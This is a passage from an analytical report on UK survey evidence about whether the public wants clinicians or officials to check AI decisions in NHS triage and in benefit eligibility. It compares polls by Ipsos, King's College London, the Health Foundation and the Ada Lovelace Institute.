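| Don't know | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Respondents favour human-led triage over AI by 14 points, with a margin of error of about three points if the sample can be treated as random. Women favour it by 30 points. Men favour AI by three points, but the margin of error on that gap is just over four points if about half the respondents were men, so men are best described as evenly split. In the technical note in *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, Ipsos says that it polled online and weighted the results, but not how it recruited the panel.

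The two statements differ in at least three ways: how soon a person gets involved, how long triage takes and how much it costs. Neither fits someone who is happy for the NHS to spend more on triage but unwilling to wait longer for it. The statements also give no length for the delay, so respondents may have pictured very different waits.

Cost probably influenced the answers less than waiting times did. Only 8% of those who chose AI gave cost savings as their main reason, while 30% gave shorter waits. Saving money was also the less popular option in the King's College London survey. Half the sample was asked whether AI should save the NHS money even without improving care, or improve care even without saving money. Of these, 74% chose better care and 13% chose savings. The other half was asked to choose between saving money and freeing up clinicians' time, and 54% chose clinicians' time while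 24% chose savings.

The word "help" in the second statement causes more trouble because it could describe Smart Triage, which books most appointments with no staff involved, or the arrangement at Wealden Ridge, where a clinician reads the AI summary and decides the next step. A patient who likes the Wealden Ridge arrangement could reasonably have chosen the first statement because a person gets involved early, or the second because the software asks the questions. So not all of the 52% rejected AI triage with a clinician's approval, and not all of the 38% endorsed AI deciding alone.

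### Why people chose as they did

Ipsos then asked people the main reason for their choice. Among the 1,977 who chose human-led triage, 32% wanted to speak to a human about their health, 30% trusted human judgement more than AI, and 24% had concerns about the accuracy and safety of AI. Another 3% cited privacy, and 2% cited bias in AI systems. Only 2% chose human-led triage mainly because they thought the current system worked well.

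Of the 1,387 who chose AI, 30% mainly wanted shorter waits for treatment and 20% better access, such as a service that is open all night or works in other languages. Another 17% thought AI would improve on the current system (Ipsos's examples were NHS 111 and GP receptionists). The rest mostly mentioned saving staff time (13%), more consistent triage (10%) or cost.

Just over half of those who chose human-led triage, or about 28% of all adults, did so because they doubted AI's judgement or safety. Having a clinician approve each result might satisfy them. If this won over all of them and put off nobody who already chose AI, support for AI triage would rise from 38% to about two-thirds. That calculation is optimistic, but it shows how many people may have chosen human-led triage because the Ipsos question offered no third option.

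Approval would help the people who wanted to speak to someone, about 17% of all adults, much less. A clinician could review a case by reading a summary, and the patient could get a text message without speaking to anyone.

King's College London found a similar balance with a different question. When asked how they felt about the NHS using AI for clinical tasks, 39% of respondents chose anxiety about whether it was safe and accurate, and 24% chose concern that healthcare would feel less human. They were reporting worries about AI rather than choosing between a human and AI, but in both surveys doubts about whether AI gets it right outnumber the wish for human contact by roughly five to three.

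### A doctor at the end of a long shift

Whether people prefer a human also depends on which human they have in mind. In a King's College London experiment, people said whether they would trust an AI system or a doctor more to get the right outcome in four medical tasks, including deciding the order of treatment in A&E. Half the sample compared the AI with "a doctor", and the other half compared it with a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift. The table combines those who trusted the doctor "somewhat more" and "much more".

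| Task | A doctor | A doctor ending a long shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providing psychological therapy | 78% | 55% | −23 points |
| Deciding the order of treatment in A&E | 65% | 50% | −15 points |
| Predicting who is most at risk of a stroke | 58% | 45% | −13 points |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% | −11 points |

For A&E, the 65% consists of 31% who trusted the doctor somewhat more and 34% who trusted the doctor much more. For the tired doctor, the two shares were 29% and 21%. If each half had about 1,046 people, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is

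$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{1046}+\frac{0.50\times0.50}{1046}}\approx0.042$$

or just over four points. Mentioning the long shift therefore cut trust in the doctor by roughly 11 to 19 points. The true range is somewhat wider, because the survey used weighting and the published percentages are rounded. Focaldata also reached people through a network of online panels, which suggests volunteers, though this matters less for a comparison between random halves than for the 65% itself. (The report gives two accounts of the weighting. One lists age, gender, region and vote at the 2024 election, and the other replaces the vote with education.)

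People still trusted a tired doctor, at the end of a long shift, over AI by three to one on A&E priority. Only part of the trust that the doctor lost went to AI. The share who trusted AI more was 10% with the ordinary doctor and 16% with the tired one, while the share who trusted both about the same rose from 21% to 27%.

However, the new wording gave the doctor a weakness and left "an AI system" unchanged. Trust might have moved just as far the other way if a third group had read about a rested doctor and an AI system that nobody had tested in their local hospital. The experiment also doesn't measure whether people want a human to assess them. Someone can believe that AI would put A&E patients in the right order and still want to be seen by a nurse.

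It is most useful as a warning about the word "doctor" in survey questions. When Alex sends in his form on the ordinary NHS route, the person who sorts it may be a receptionist, and no one knows how much of the 65% would remain if the question said "receptionist" instead. Similarly, for review, the doctor in the second column could be a GP who has to approve AI summaries at seven in the evening after a full day of appointments.

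### When the AI and the doctor disagree

The survey's best evidence on whether people want a human to *check* comes from a question about conflict. King's College London asked what should happen if an AI system approved by the NHS disagreed with the respondent's own doctor about a diagnosis:

- 55% wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis before anyone made a decision.
- 26% wanted their own doctor to have the final say.
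- 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves.
- 7% wanted to follow the AI's advice if evidence showed that it was more accurate than doctors in that type of case.

Four in five people would leave the decision to a doctor. But if the first doctor disagreed with the software, most of them wanted someone else to look at the case rather than have that doctor overrule the software. This gives the AI a real role in the consultation.

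The second doctor was free in this question but would be expensive in triage. In the comparison of 649 cases, GPs and Visiba's software gave different urgency ratings to about one patient in six, so requiring a second GP for every disagreement would add a review for about one request in six. Many of those differences were presumably small, and a practice could reserve the second opinion for cases where the patient would otherwise wait days longer.

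People may also blame the clinicians who do the checking. If a professional using AI missed a problem on a scan or X-ray, 34% of respondents would hold the professional most responsible, 24% the hospital or trust that introduced the AI, and 6% the company that developed it.

### Notice and a way out

Some people want to keep AI out of their own case. King's College London asked people about an AI tool that judges how urgently a patient needs to be seen and decides their place in the queue. Of those surveyed, 58% said the NHS should tell patients in advance and let them opt out, 17% wanted notice without an opt-out, and 18% thought no notice was necessary.

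People were no keener on an opt-out when the AI made the decision than when it advised someone who did. The share who wanted one was also 58% for a tool that flags concerns on X-rays for a professional to assess, and was highest of the four tools, at 63%, for one that suggests possible diagnoses for a professional to consider. This makes it doubtful that the 58% reflects a demand for human decisions. People seem to want a say over whether AI is used at all, which a human check does not provide.

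People may want the option to opt out of AI without planning to use it. *The Invisible Algorithm* (2026), an April poll of 2,000 UK adults by the market research company Censuswide, found that 43% would opt out of AI in their care if they could, 23% would not, and 31% had not decided. Actual opt-out rates could be far lower. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) found that 27% of people thought they had opted out of sharing their NHS data, while the official rate was 5.62%. Among those comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out, so even people who do opt out may not be opposed.

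Patients can already partly avoid the NHS App tool, because NHS England has promised that they can still contact their practice in the traditional ways. But in some practices a receptionist enters callers' answers into the same software, so a patient who phoned to avoid AI triage would get it without noticing.

According to *Chapter 7* of the government's account of a public summit on the future of the NHS, people who discussed the app there accepted it as triage for mostly healthy patients only if those patients could easily book a GP appointment instead. The account acknowledges that the app saves little if many patients choose the appointment.

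### AI decisions with no one reviewing them

King's College London also asked about the absence of review. The question was in which circumstances, if any, people would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a healthcare professional reviewing them. Respondents could tick as many answers as they liked:

| Answer | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| None of these, a professional will always have to review AI decisions | 36% |
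| For minor or non-urgent conditions only | 27% |
| Once AI has proved as accurate as professionals | 23% |
| Once AI has proved more accurate than professionals | 23% |
| Where it would significantly reduce waiting times | 16% |

The percentages add up to 125 because one person could tick several circumstances. For the same reason, adding the last four rows does not give the share of people who would accept an unreviewed decision. That share could be as low as 27%, if the same people ticked every box, or as high as 64%, if everyone who did not tick "none" ticked something else. It is probably well above the "around one in four" who, according to the report's heading, see scenarios in which they would trust AI to have the final say. One in four is roughly the figure for each of the more popular scenarios.

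The 36% is the share who would allow no exceptions, so it is a minimum for how many people want human review in an ordinary case. Someone who ticked only "minor or non-urgent conditions" may want a professional to review everything else. It would therefore be wrong to report that 64% of the public would accept having no human check.

The most popular exception, letting AI decide alone on non-urgent problems, is also circular for triage, because the purpose of triage is to find out which problems are non-urgent. If the same software makes that judgement, no one reviews the cases it classes as non-urgent.

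In the Ipsos survey, 38% chose faster AI triage, but only 16% told King's College London they would give up human review for a much shorter wait. The question formats differ too much to compare these figures directly, but the wording suggests one explanation for the gap. Ipsos said that a human might not assess patients *initially*, which left room for one later, whereas the King's College London question ruled out review. Some of the 38% probably assumed that a person would see the case soon afterwards.

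### Women, men and the puzzle of the youngest adults

Women are more cautious than men on nearly every measure. In the Ipsos survey, they were 15 points more likely to choose human-led triage. In the King's College London survey, they were more likely to oppose clinical AI and to insist on review. King's Health Partners (2026), the health partnership that co-sponsored the research, reported that women were 7 to 11 points more likely than men to want notice and an opt-out. Censuswide found little difference between the sexes in who would actually opt out, although 40% of women and 33% of men would prefer a provider that used no AI.

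The differences by age are harder to explain. The next table shows, by age, the share who opposed the NHS using AI to help professionals with clinical decisions, such as diagnosis and treatment, and the share who said a professional must always review AI decisions.

| Group | Respondents | Oppose clinical AI | Always want review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 222 | 49% | 21% |
| 25–34 | 356 | 36% | 30% |
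| 35–44 | 337 | 38% | 30% |
| 45–54 | 354 | 35% | 36% |
| 55–64 | 331 | 41% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 494 | 36% | 47% |
| Women | 1,067 | 46% | 40% |
| Men | 1,021 | 30% | 31% |

Across the whole sample, 37% supported clinical AI and 38% opposed it. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to oppose it and the least likely to insist on human review. Compared with people aged 65 and over, they were 13 percentage points more likely to oppose clinical AI, with a margin of error of about eight points, and 26 points less likely to insist on review, with a margin of about seven. These margins are wide because the sample included only 222 people aged 18 to 24, but chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

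At least 28% of the youngest group must have opposed AI that helps a doctor without saying that a professional must always review what AI decides. Among the oldest, at least 11% insisted on review but did not oppose clinical AI. The older group's answers fit the view that AI should be used but checked. The younger group's answers can also be consistent, because the two questions assume different things. The first is about the NHS using AI and does not specify how good it is. In the second, two of the four exceptions assume that AI has already proved at least as accurate as professionals. A student who distrusts today's software could oppose it and also agree that proven software would need no supervision. The report gives the age breakdown only for the "none" answer, so it is unclear whether young people chose those two exceptions.

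Young people may also have concerns that a clinician's check would not resolve. In the same survey, 28% of 18-to-24-year-olds expected AI to make healthcare providers worse at treating people of all ethnicities fairly, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. A GP who approves results one patient at a time would struggle to notice if the software underrates a whole group.

Careless answers might explain why so few young people insisted on review, but not why so many opposed clinical AI. If respondents chose among the five review answers at random, a fifth would pick "none", which is almost exactly the figure for the youngest group. Random answers to the five-point question on clinical AI would produce 40% opposition, but 49% of this group opposed it.

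One of the researchers, Amy Clark, said the scepticism among women and young people challenges the idea that familiarity with technology creates acceptance. That is partly fair, but people aged 25 to 34, the heaviest users of chatbots (92% had tried one), were no more opposed to clinical AI than pensioners were. Other polls don't settle the matter. Censuswide found that 51% of people aged 18 to 28 would opt out of AI in their care, eight points above average, which supports the finding on young people's opposition. But YouGov found in December 2025 that younger Britons were more open to AI in general. I would be more confident in my reading of the age pattern if another survey had put both questions to a larger group of young adults.

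### The app tool, and people who already ask AI first

No published UK poll appears to have covered the NHS App triage tool since NHS England announced the rollout in July 2026. The closest evidence comes from a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 people and concerns a related feature called "My NHS GP". Pulse's *NHS App ‘GP in your pocket’ function could face patient resistance* reports that 49% were willing to use it for non-urgent care and 32% were not. These figures measure willingness to use the feature, which is weaker evidence of preference than a choice between it and a human.

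People may also react to AI differently from how they expect to. King's College London found that 54% of the 171 people who said a professional had used an AI chatbot during a consultation with them had been comfortable with it. Among the other respondents, 24% thought they would be. Experience may have reassured the first group, or the professionals may have mentioned the chatbot mainly to patients who seemed unlikely to mind.

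Many people already let AI assess them first, outside the NHS. In the same survey, 15% of adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor* (2026) reported that these people "prefer" chatbots to their doctor, but the survey did not ask whether they did. A quarter of all those who had used AI for health advice gave long NHS waits as one of their top three reasons, and using a chatbot because of a long wait does not show a preference for AI.

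Even so, 39% of these users turned to a chatbot partly because they weren't sure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP. These people, about 16% of all adults, were in effect using chatbots for triage. Most users said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice, but 21% had decided against seeking it because of something a chatbot told them. Some of them will have been right to stay at home, but no clinician saw the chatbot's answers to those who were wrong.

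## How a staff check changes support for AI in the NHS

People are much less happy for the NHS to use AI when they read that staff will not check its decisions. The best evidence is a split-sample experiment in the Health Foundation's surveys of 2024 and 2025. Both surveys asked whether people would be happy for the NHS to use AI for six tasks, some clinical and some not. A random half of respondents read that healthcare staff would check any decisions, and the other half read that staff were not intended to check them.

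### With and without the check

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports the later survey, which Censuswide ran with 8,000 people aged 16 and over between 30 July and 1 October 2025. If staff checked the decision, 50% would be happy for AI to choose a medicine or course of treatment for them, and 35% would not. Net support was +15 points, with a margin of error of about three points for a random sample of 4,000. Without the check, support fell markedly, most of all for diagnosis and treatment.

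The Health Foundation's *AI in health care* (2024) shows how large the fall can be. These are the net scores for two of the six tasks in the survey of June and July 2024, which had 7,201 respondents:

| Task | Staff check | No check intended | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters about appointments and test results | +39 | +2 | 37 points |
| Choosing a medicine or course of treatment | +15 | −40 | 55 points |

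Net support for using AI to record notes of appointments was +36 with a staff check. Net support was positive for all six tasks with a check and negative for almost all of them without one.

Each person who is happy with a check and unhappy without one counts twice in the fall, so the share of people whose answer depends on the check must be at least half of it:

$$\text{share affected}\ \geq\ \frac{15-(-40)}{2}=27.5\%$$

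At least a quarter of the public would answer differently about treatment, and at least 18.5% would do so about a letter. The 55-point fall has a margin of error of about four points, so it is too large to be due to chance.

### What people assume when nobody mentions a check

The experiment had no third group that read nothing about checking, so it is unclear whether the promise of a check reassured people or being told there would be no check alarmed them.

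Another question in the same surveys suggests that the difference came mostly from alarm at the lack of a check. In both years, 54% supported and 33% opposed the use of AI for patient care "like diagnosing illness and recommending treatment", for net support of +21. That question did not mention a check, yet its score is close to the +15 for treatment choice with a check and far from the −40 without one. The pattern is the same for administrative tasks, where net support in 2024 was +33 when no check was mentioned, compared with +39 for checked letters and +2 for unchecked ones.

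The comparison is rough, because supporting AI in general is different from being happy for it to choose your own medicine. But people seem to assume that a member of staff is involved. The wording of the 2024 survey encouraged this assumption by stating that the NHS uses AI "to support staff with diagnosing and treating illness". If this reading is right, NHS England would gain few supporters for its triage tool by promising clinical review, which most people already expect, but could lose many by announcing that some patients will not get it.

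The wording of the second version may also have reduced support, because "not intended to be checked" sounds like neglect. A supplier would describe the same system as giving an instant answer, with regular audits, and people might react less negatively to that description.

### Little change in a year

According to the Health Foundation, the drop in support when staff don't check the AI was slightly smaller in 2025 than in 2024. For treatment choice, net support with a check was +15 in both years, so if the gap in support between checked and unchecked AI narrowed, it was because people objected less to unchecked AI. For a single task, a change in this gap of less than about five points could plausibly be due to chance.

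Attitudes to AI in the NHS show little sign of a wider shift. Support for AI in patient care stayed at 54%, while support for administrative uses rose from 61% to 66%. The share who expected AI to improve the quality of care rose from 33% to 38%, mainly because of a rise among people in managerial and professional households. Views on software that supports triage decisions have barely moved since 2023, although more people now say they know how the NHS uses technology. These figures give no reason to expect that familiarity will soon make the staff check unnecessary.

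### A check or a fast result

The Health Foundation acknowledged in 2024 that its experiment asked about checking in the abstract. The question did not mention that staff who check AI outputs have less time for other patients. The 2025 survey asked which statement was more important in each of five pairs about AI in healthcare.

| First statement | Chose first | Chose second | Second statement |
|---|---|---|---|
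| Plenty of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | 28% | AI tools available quickly |
| Strict rules and regulations | 71% | 29% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK |
| A human checks the AI's outputs | 70% | 30% | Test results as quickly as possible |
| AI tools as accurate as possible | 50% | 50% | Being able to explain the AI's results |
| Health advice always from a person | 55% | 45% | Health advice as quickly as possible |

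People preferred a human check to speed by 40 points, but preferred advice from a person to speed by only ten points. Since 70% chose the check over speed and 45% chose fast advice over advice from a person, at least 15% must have done both. They want someone to check the AI's work but do not insist on getting their advice from a person, so an AI triage tool whose results a clinician approves would suit them well.

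The word "always" probably lowered support for personal advice, because a person who wants a nurse for chest pain may accept software for a blister. Even so, the 55% is close to the result of Ipsos's earlier question on triage, in which 58% of those who chose one of the two options preferred human-led triage and 42% preferred AI tools. On this evidence, people are fairly evenly split on whether a human should deal with them first, but much more united in wanting a human to check.

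The 70% figure is weaker evidence about triage than it looks. The two options concerned test results and didn't specify how long the delay would be. A day's delay matters little for a routine cholesterol result, but in triage a delay could cause the harm that the check is meant to prevent. People were also choosing the more important of two good things, which is easier than accepting a stated drawback.

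The preference for evidence over speed is awkward for the NHS App tool. The results NHS England has published from its pilot concern a phone queue and patient satisfaction, and the rollout is already under way.

### The staff who would do the checking

In 2024 the Health Foundation also asked people to pick the main disadvantages of AI in healthcare from a list of ten. The most common choice, at 30%, was that staff would not question the AI's decision even if it was wrong, which is known as automation bias. People also chose inaccurate decisions (28%) and AI's inability to show real empathy or kindness (24%).

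So the public values the check and also suspects that it may fail. The Health Foundation's 2025 survey of 2,027 NHS staff gives some grounds for the suspicion, because staff have much more confidence in AI than patients do:

| Statement | Public: agree / disagree | Staff: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe to use for patient care | 32% / 23% | 61% / 13% |
| AI will make the right decisions about patient care | 29% / 26% | 58% / 16% |
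| AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness | 24% / 36% | 50% / 26% |

Half of the staff thought AI was better than a doctor at diagnosis. A GP who believes this and has three minutes for a request has little reason to overrule the software. The staff may be right, though, and someone who trusts a tool can still check it carefully. The sample also included administrative workers, who would not approve clinical results. Still, patients who are reassured by a staff check may expect the reviewer to be more sceptical of AI than the one they will get.

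### Triage in a random sample

Both rounds of the experiment used Censuswide's online panel. In 2025 the Health Foundation added 240 telephone interviews with adults at risk of digital exclusion, to reach people whom such panels miss. Each interviewee met at least two of three conditions: being 65 or older, having a household income under £25,000, and having no qualifications gained after age 18. These interviews helped, but they made up only 3% of the sample.

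A second survey had a better sample and covered triage. In December 2025 the Health Foundation surveyed 2,214 UK adults through KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos' *Half of the public avoided seeking help from their GP* describes as a random probability online panel. The questions covered several uses of AI in the NHS, with and without human oversight.

Removing oversight made every use less acceptable, and the drop was largest for higher-risk clinical uses. Acceptance was highest for administrative tasks and fell as AI became more involved in clinical decisions. Triage and prioritisation were consistently the least acceptable uses.

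This confirms the direction of the Censuswide result in a sample that did not consist of volunteers, so the public's preference for a check is not an artefact of opt-in panels. The ranking also shows that it is risky to apply an answer about one use of AI to another. The 54% who support AI for patient care were thinking about diagnosis and treatment, and support would probably have been lower if the question had been about deciding who waits.

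It is odd that triage comes last, since choosing the wrong medicine can also kill. This may be because people see triage as rationing. An AI that sorts requests may keep the patient from seeing a doctor, whereas one that reads a scan gives the patient a result. The King's College London experiment on trust fits this explanation, because people favoured the doctor over AI more often for deciding the order of treatment in A&E than for detecting skin cancer. If rationing is the objection, having a clinician approve the AI's results would only partly address it, because the patient would still not see anyone.

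Many respondents said that AI must be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals. A consistent minority thought it would never be safe enough, so no check will satisfy them.

### What 78 people meant by oversight

In March and April 2026, Ipsos held deliberative workshops for the Health Foundation with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The research was for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

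*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that participants largely supported AI in healthcare, provided there were strong safeguards. Participants had heard from experts, looked at real uses of AI and compared ways of regulating them. They had then discussed what regulation should aim for, how to weigh accuracy, speed and fairness against each other, and what would make the rules trustworthy.

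Accuracy was participants' first priority. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that they generally wanted an AI tool to match or beat the clinician who would otherwise do the work, assuming ordinary conditions and no rush. This is a demanding standard because that clinician has time to think, unlike the doctor at the end of a long shift in the King's College London experiment. But it is lower than the standard set by many KnowledgePanel respondents, who compared AI with the *best* professionals. Discussion may have made people more realistic, although the two groups answered different questions.

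Participants valued speed because it could shorten waits, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They were therefore stricter than the 23% in the King's College London survey who would accept decisions without review once AI had proved as accurate as professionals.

"Oversight" had at least two meanings in these discussions. One was a clinician staying in charge and using AI as a tool, which participants thought most important for higher-risk uses such as diagnosis. The other was supervision of the product, for which they wanted continuous monitoring after it goes into use, clear accountability, and regulators who can step in when something goes wrong. A clinician's oversight protects Alex on the day he reports his cough, but monitoring might take several months to reveal that the software underrates coughs in people who have recently stopped smoking, which would be too late to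 help him.

The participants were willing to relax the rules for lower-risk uses such as administrative tasks, provided that "robust oversight remained in place for all uses". Overseeing every use does not require a person to check every case. If a practice let AI write all its appointment letters and a manager read fifty of them a month, that use would have human oversight even though most letters went out unread.

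It is also not obvious where triage belongs on this scale. Smart Triage books appointments, which looks like administration, and a company could describe the product that way. But it also decides whether an appointment can wait three weeks, which is a clinical judgement. The lighter rules that participants accepted for administrative tasks should therefore not apply to it merely because it books appointments.

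The 78 participants broadly reflected the UK population, although all three locations were in England and Wales. The subject may also have steered the discussion, since people who spend several sessions on how to regulate something are likely to conclude that it needs regulation. Their reasons are still more useful than quick survey answers, especially where they explain what a word like "oversight" should cover.

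### Carers, young people and people with learning disabilities

The charity coalition National Voices held separate discussions with groups whose needs a general workshop may miss. The 26 participants were 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Each group met online for two hours in March 2026 and discussed software that writes up consultations, diagnostic AI, and an AI system for triage and booking.

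National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* describes participants as broadly supportive of AI with safeguards and human oversight. They wanted AI to support professional judgement, and they wanted clear opportunities to speak to a healthcare professional when needed. Like the survey respondents, they generally found administrative uses more acceptable than tools that influence triage, diagnosis or treatment.

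A clinician's check cannot replace that conversation. Unpaid carers in the discussions thought that AI would miss emotional context and nuance, and a clinician relying on a summary written by the same AI could miss them too. A mother who knows that her son goes quiet when he is in pain needs a chance to say so, and a two-minute phone call might help her more than a careful review of the form.

People with a learning disability set firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions and would tolerate fewer errors than the other groups. They also pointed out that services that start online can be hard to use. Carers wanted other ways to access the service, so that people with complex needs would not end up with a slower, second-tier service. They disagreed among themselves about how much speed to give up for reassurance.

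Six people cannot represent everyone with a learning disability, but discussions like these can reveal a problem that a designer has overlooked, and one participant may be enough for that. The problem here is that a staff check at the end of the process does not help someone who could not complete the initial form.

Views on AI also differ by socioeconomic group. In the Health Foundation's 2025 survey, the lowest group, which includes people who depend on benefits, was the only one in which more people expected AI to make care worse (28%) than better (22%). In England, 35% of this group would be happy to get AI-generated advice for non-urgent care through the NHS App, and 36% would not.

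### Thirty-two earlier studies

In December 2025 the Health Foundation also reviewed UK research on public attitudes to AI in healthcare published since 2020. It screened 503 papers and included 32 studies. In most of them, a majority of participants found AI acceptable, particularly when it supported professionals without replacing them. Human oversight was the most consistently cited condition of acceptance. Participants were much less confident in AI when it worked alone, especially when the stakes were high.

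The review warns that the studies vary widely in quality, that many had small and unrepresentative samples, and that most asked about hypothetical scenarios. More studies of the same kind would not fix the last weakness, because 32 studies could all share the same error if people imagine AI as more error-prone than it is, or the checking doctor as less hurried than she is. Few of the studies looked at people who had used AI in their own care. A patient may stop caring whether anyone checks an app's advice after it has correctly sent her to a pharmacist four times, but she will care a great deal if it has sent her home with appendicitis.

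The studies also agree on the direction of the effect. Oversight is the most common condition for support, but this does not show how much oversight people want or what they would give up to get it.

### From "a check" to "every case"

The evidence clearly supports part of the case for requiring a clinician to approve every AI triage result before the patient sees it. Most people would be unhappy if AI made clinical decisions and nobody checked any of them. The tendency was the same in a random sample as among volunteers, and people who learned about the subject still demanded oversight.

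It is harder to conclude that staff need to check every decision. In the Health Foundation's experiment, staff checked either every decision or none, so it could not show how people would feel about a check of some decisions. In the 2024 figures for treatment choice, if 15% of people were undecided in both halves of the sample, as in the checked half in 2025, then 50% were happy with a full check and 22.5% were happy with no check. If a third group had read about a partial check, the share who were happy could have been anywhere between those two figures, assuming more checking puts nobody off. A share near 50% would mean that checking the remaining cases adds little support, while a share near 22.5% would mean that the partial check itself adds little.

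Some review rules would create much more work than others. In the evaluation by Painter and colleagues, a rule that a clinician must approve every self-care result would have covered the 12.8% of patients whom the software classed as possibly needing only self-care. Extending the rule to everyone who could wait beyond that day would have raised the share to nearly three-quarters. The experiment is equally compatible with the public seeing these rules as very different or hardly noticing the difference.

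The KnowledgePanel survey has the same limitation because it compared uses with and without oversight. The trade-off between a human check and fast results doesn't specify how many results the human checks. National Voices' participants wanted access to a professional "when needed", which if anything suggests that some patients will not need one.

The workshops come closest of the Health Foundation's studies to addressing the official's claim, because participants considered how safeguards should vary with risk. Their views support strict oversight of AI in clinical decisions but do not settle whether a person must see each decision. In the King's College London survey, respondents were asked directly about exceptions, and 36% allowed none. This is a substantial minority, but well below the 70% who put a human check ahead of fast test results. An official would be wrong to cite the 70% as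 support for universal approval.

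## What people think about AI in benefit decisions

Research on AI in benefit decisions mostly measures how worried people are, and little of it covers who they think should decide. The best sample comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The two institutes surveyed 3,513 UK residents through a probability panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024, with a response rate of 62%. Interviewers telephoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk, so the sample includes some of the people whom online panels miss.

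### Concern about something few people had heard of

The survey covered eight uses of AI, from driverless cars to cancer scans. Only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, the lowest awareness of any use in the survey. 47% thought this use was beneficial, and 59% were concerned about it. At least 41% were therefore concerned about a use of AI they had not heard of before.

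Some people had understandably not heard of it, since DWP said no model of this kind was in live service at scale. The 59% figure measures reactions to AI assessing who qualifies for money. People might feel differently about software that, like the advances model, picks out some requests for an official to read.

Two years earlier, in the institutes' first survey, 44% were concerned about this use. The rise to 59% was the sharpest for any use of AI that both surveys covered, according to *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which runs the panel. The 15-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the first survey covered Great Britain and the second the whole UK, and the Ada Lovelace Institute treats comparisons between them as indicative. Concern also rose for most other uses, so part of the increase probably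 reflects unease about AI in general.

It is unclear whether opinion was already negative in 2022/23. The institutes calculate a net score by subtracting each person's level of concern from the benefit they see. Their summary implies the welfare score was positive in the first survey, but they call it negative in a later chapter. According to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, the institute's next poll, of 1,928 adults in late 2025, dealt only with regulation. It therefore did not update the 59% figure, which is now two years old.

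### What people expect AI to do better and worse

Respondents could tick as many benefits and concerns as they liked. Some items on the two lists are near opposites:

| Issue | AI would be better | AI would be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 52% expected faster decisions | 17% expected delays |
| Staffing | 43% expected savings | 45% expected job cuts |
| Discrimination | 39% expected less than from welfare officers | 14% expected more |
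| Accuracy | 23% expected more than from welfare officers | 35% expected less |
| Security of personal information | 13% expected it to improve | 33% expected it to get worse |

Thirty-nine per cent thought AI would reduce human error. The most common concerns were about issues that the list of benefits did not cover. People worried that welfare officers would rely too heavily on the technology (60%), that AI would be less able than officers to consider individual circumstances (60%), that it would be hard to understand how AI reached decisions (54%), and that nobody would know who was responsible for a mistake (52%). Forty-seven per cent worried that the system would gather personal information that others might share.

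People who expected AI to discriminate less than welfare officers outnumbered those who expected it to discriminate more by nearly three to one. Respondents had much less faith in its accuracy, so they may have imagined a system that treats everyone alike but often makes mistakes.

The two leading concerns suggest different remedies. People who fear that officers will rely too heavily on AI already expect an officer to be involved, but doubt that the officer will think independently. The Health Foundation also found this fear of automation bias among the public. A rule requiring an officer to approve each decision would do little to reassure them. The concern about individual circumstances is a better argument for human involvement. For example, a claimant whose working hours change from week to week because she looks after her mother may need to explain this to someone.

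These concerns do not show that people prefer human review, because respondents did not say whether they wanted an official to check AI's assessments of eligibility, or whether a check would make them less concerned. A check would not address some of their concerns, such as the risk of a data leak.

### What would make people more comfortable

When the institutes asked what would make people more comfortable with AI in general, 72% of respondents chose laws and regulation, 65% chose procedures for appealing against its decisions, and 61% chose information about how it had reached a decision about them. In the first survey, 59% chose appeal procedures, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023).

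*Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes report, uses the same data and gives the full wording of the appeal option as "clear procedures in place for appealing to a human specialist". So 65% of people chose review on request, by a person with relevant expertise, after AI has made a decision. But the list gave no drawbacks for any option, and people who would feel more comfortable with an appeal could still be uncomfortable.

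Another question came closer to asking who should decide. Respondents read that AI can often make decisions faster and more accurately than a human, but that it may not always be possible to explain those decisions. 37% said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. People aged 55 and over chose human decisions more often than any other answer, while those aged 18 to 34 were most likely to say that an explanation should sometimes be given even if that makes decisions less accurate. All the other answers were about how to balance accuracy and explanation, so none fitted people who would accept AI with a human check.

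### People on low incomes

People on low incomes are more likely to need benefits, and the institutes recruited extra respondents from this group. It consisted of 1,319 people with a monthly household income of £1,500 or less, adjusted for household size. Of these, 68% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the whole public and 69% of people with few digital skills.

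Five points is a small gap, but income matters more for benefits than for any of the other seven uses. Sippy and colleagues found that people above the income threshold gave the welfare use a net score 0.35 higher than people below it, on a scale from −3 to +3, after allowing for age, education, ethnicity, digital skills and political views. About a third of one group moving one step on the four-point scale for benefit or concern would produce a gap of that size. The difference is real, but the two groups overlap heavily.

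Concern about the welfare use was higher among Black respondents, at 71%. The sample included only 198 Black respondents, so the margin of error is more than six points even before accounting for weighting. The difference in net scores between Black respondents and others was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for income and the other characteristics.

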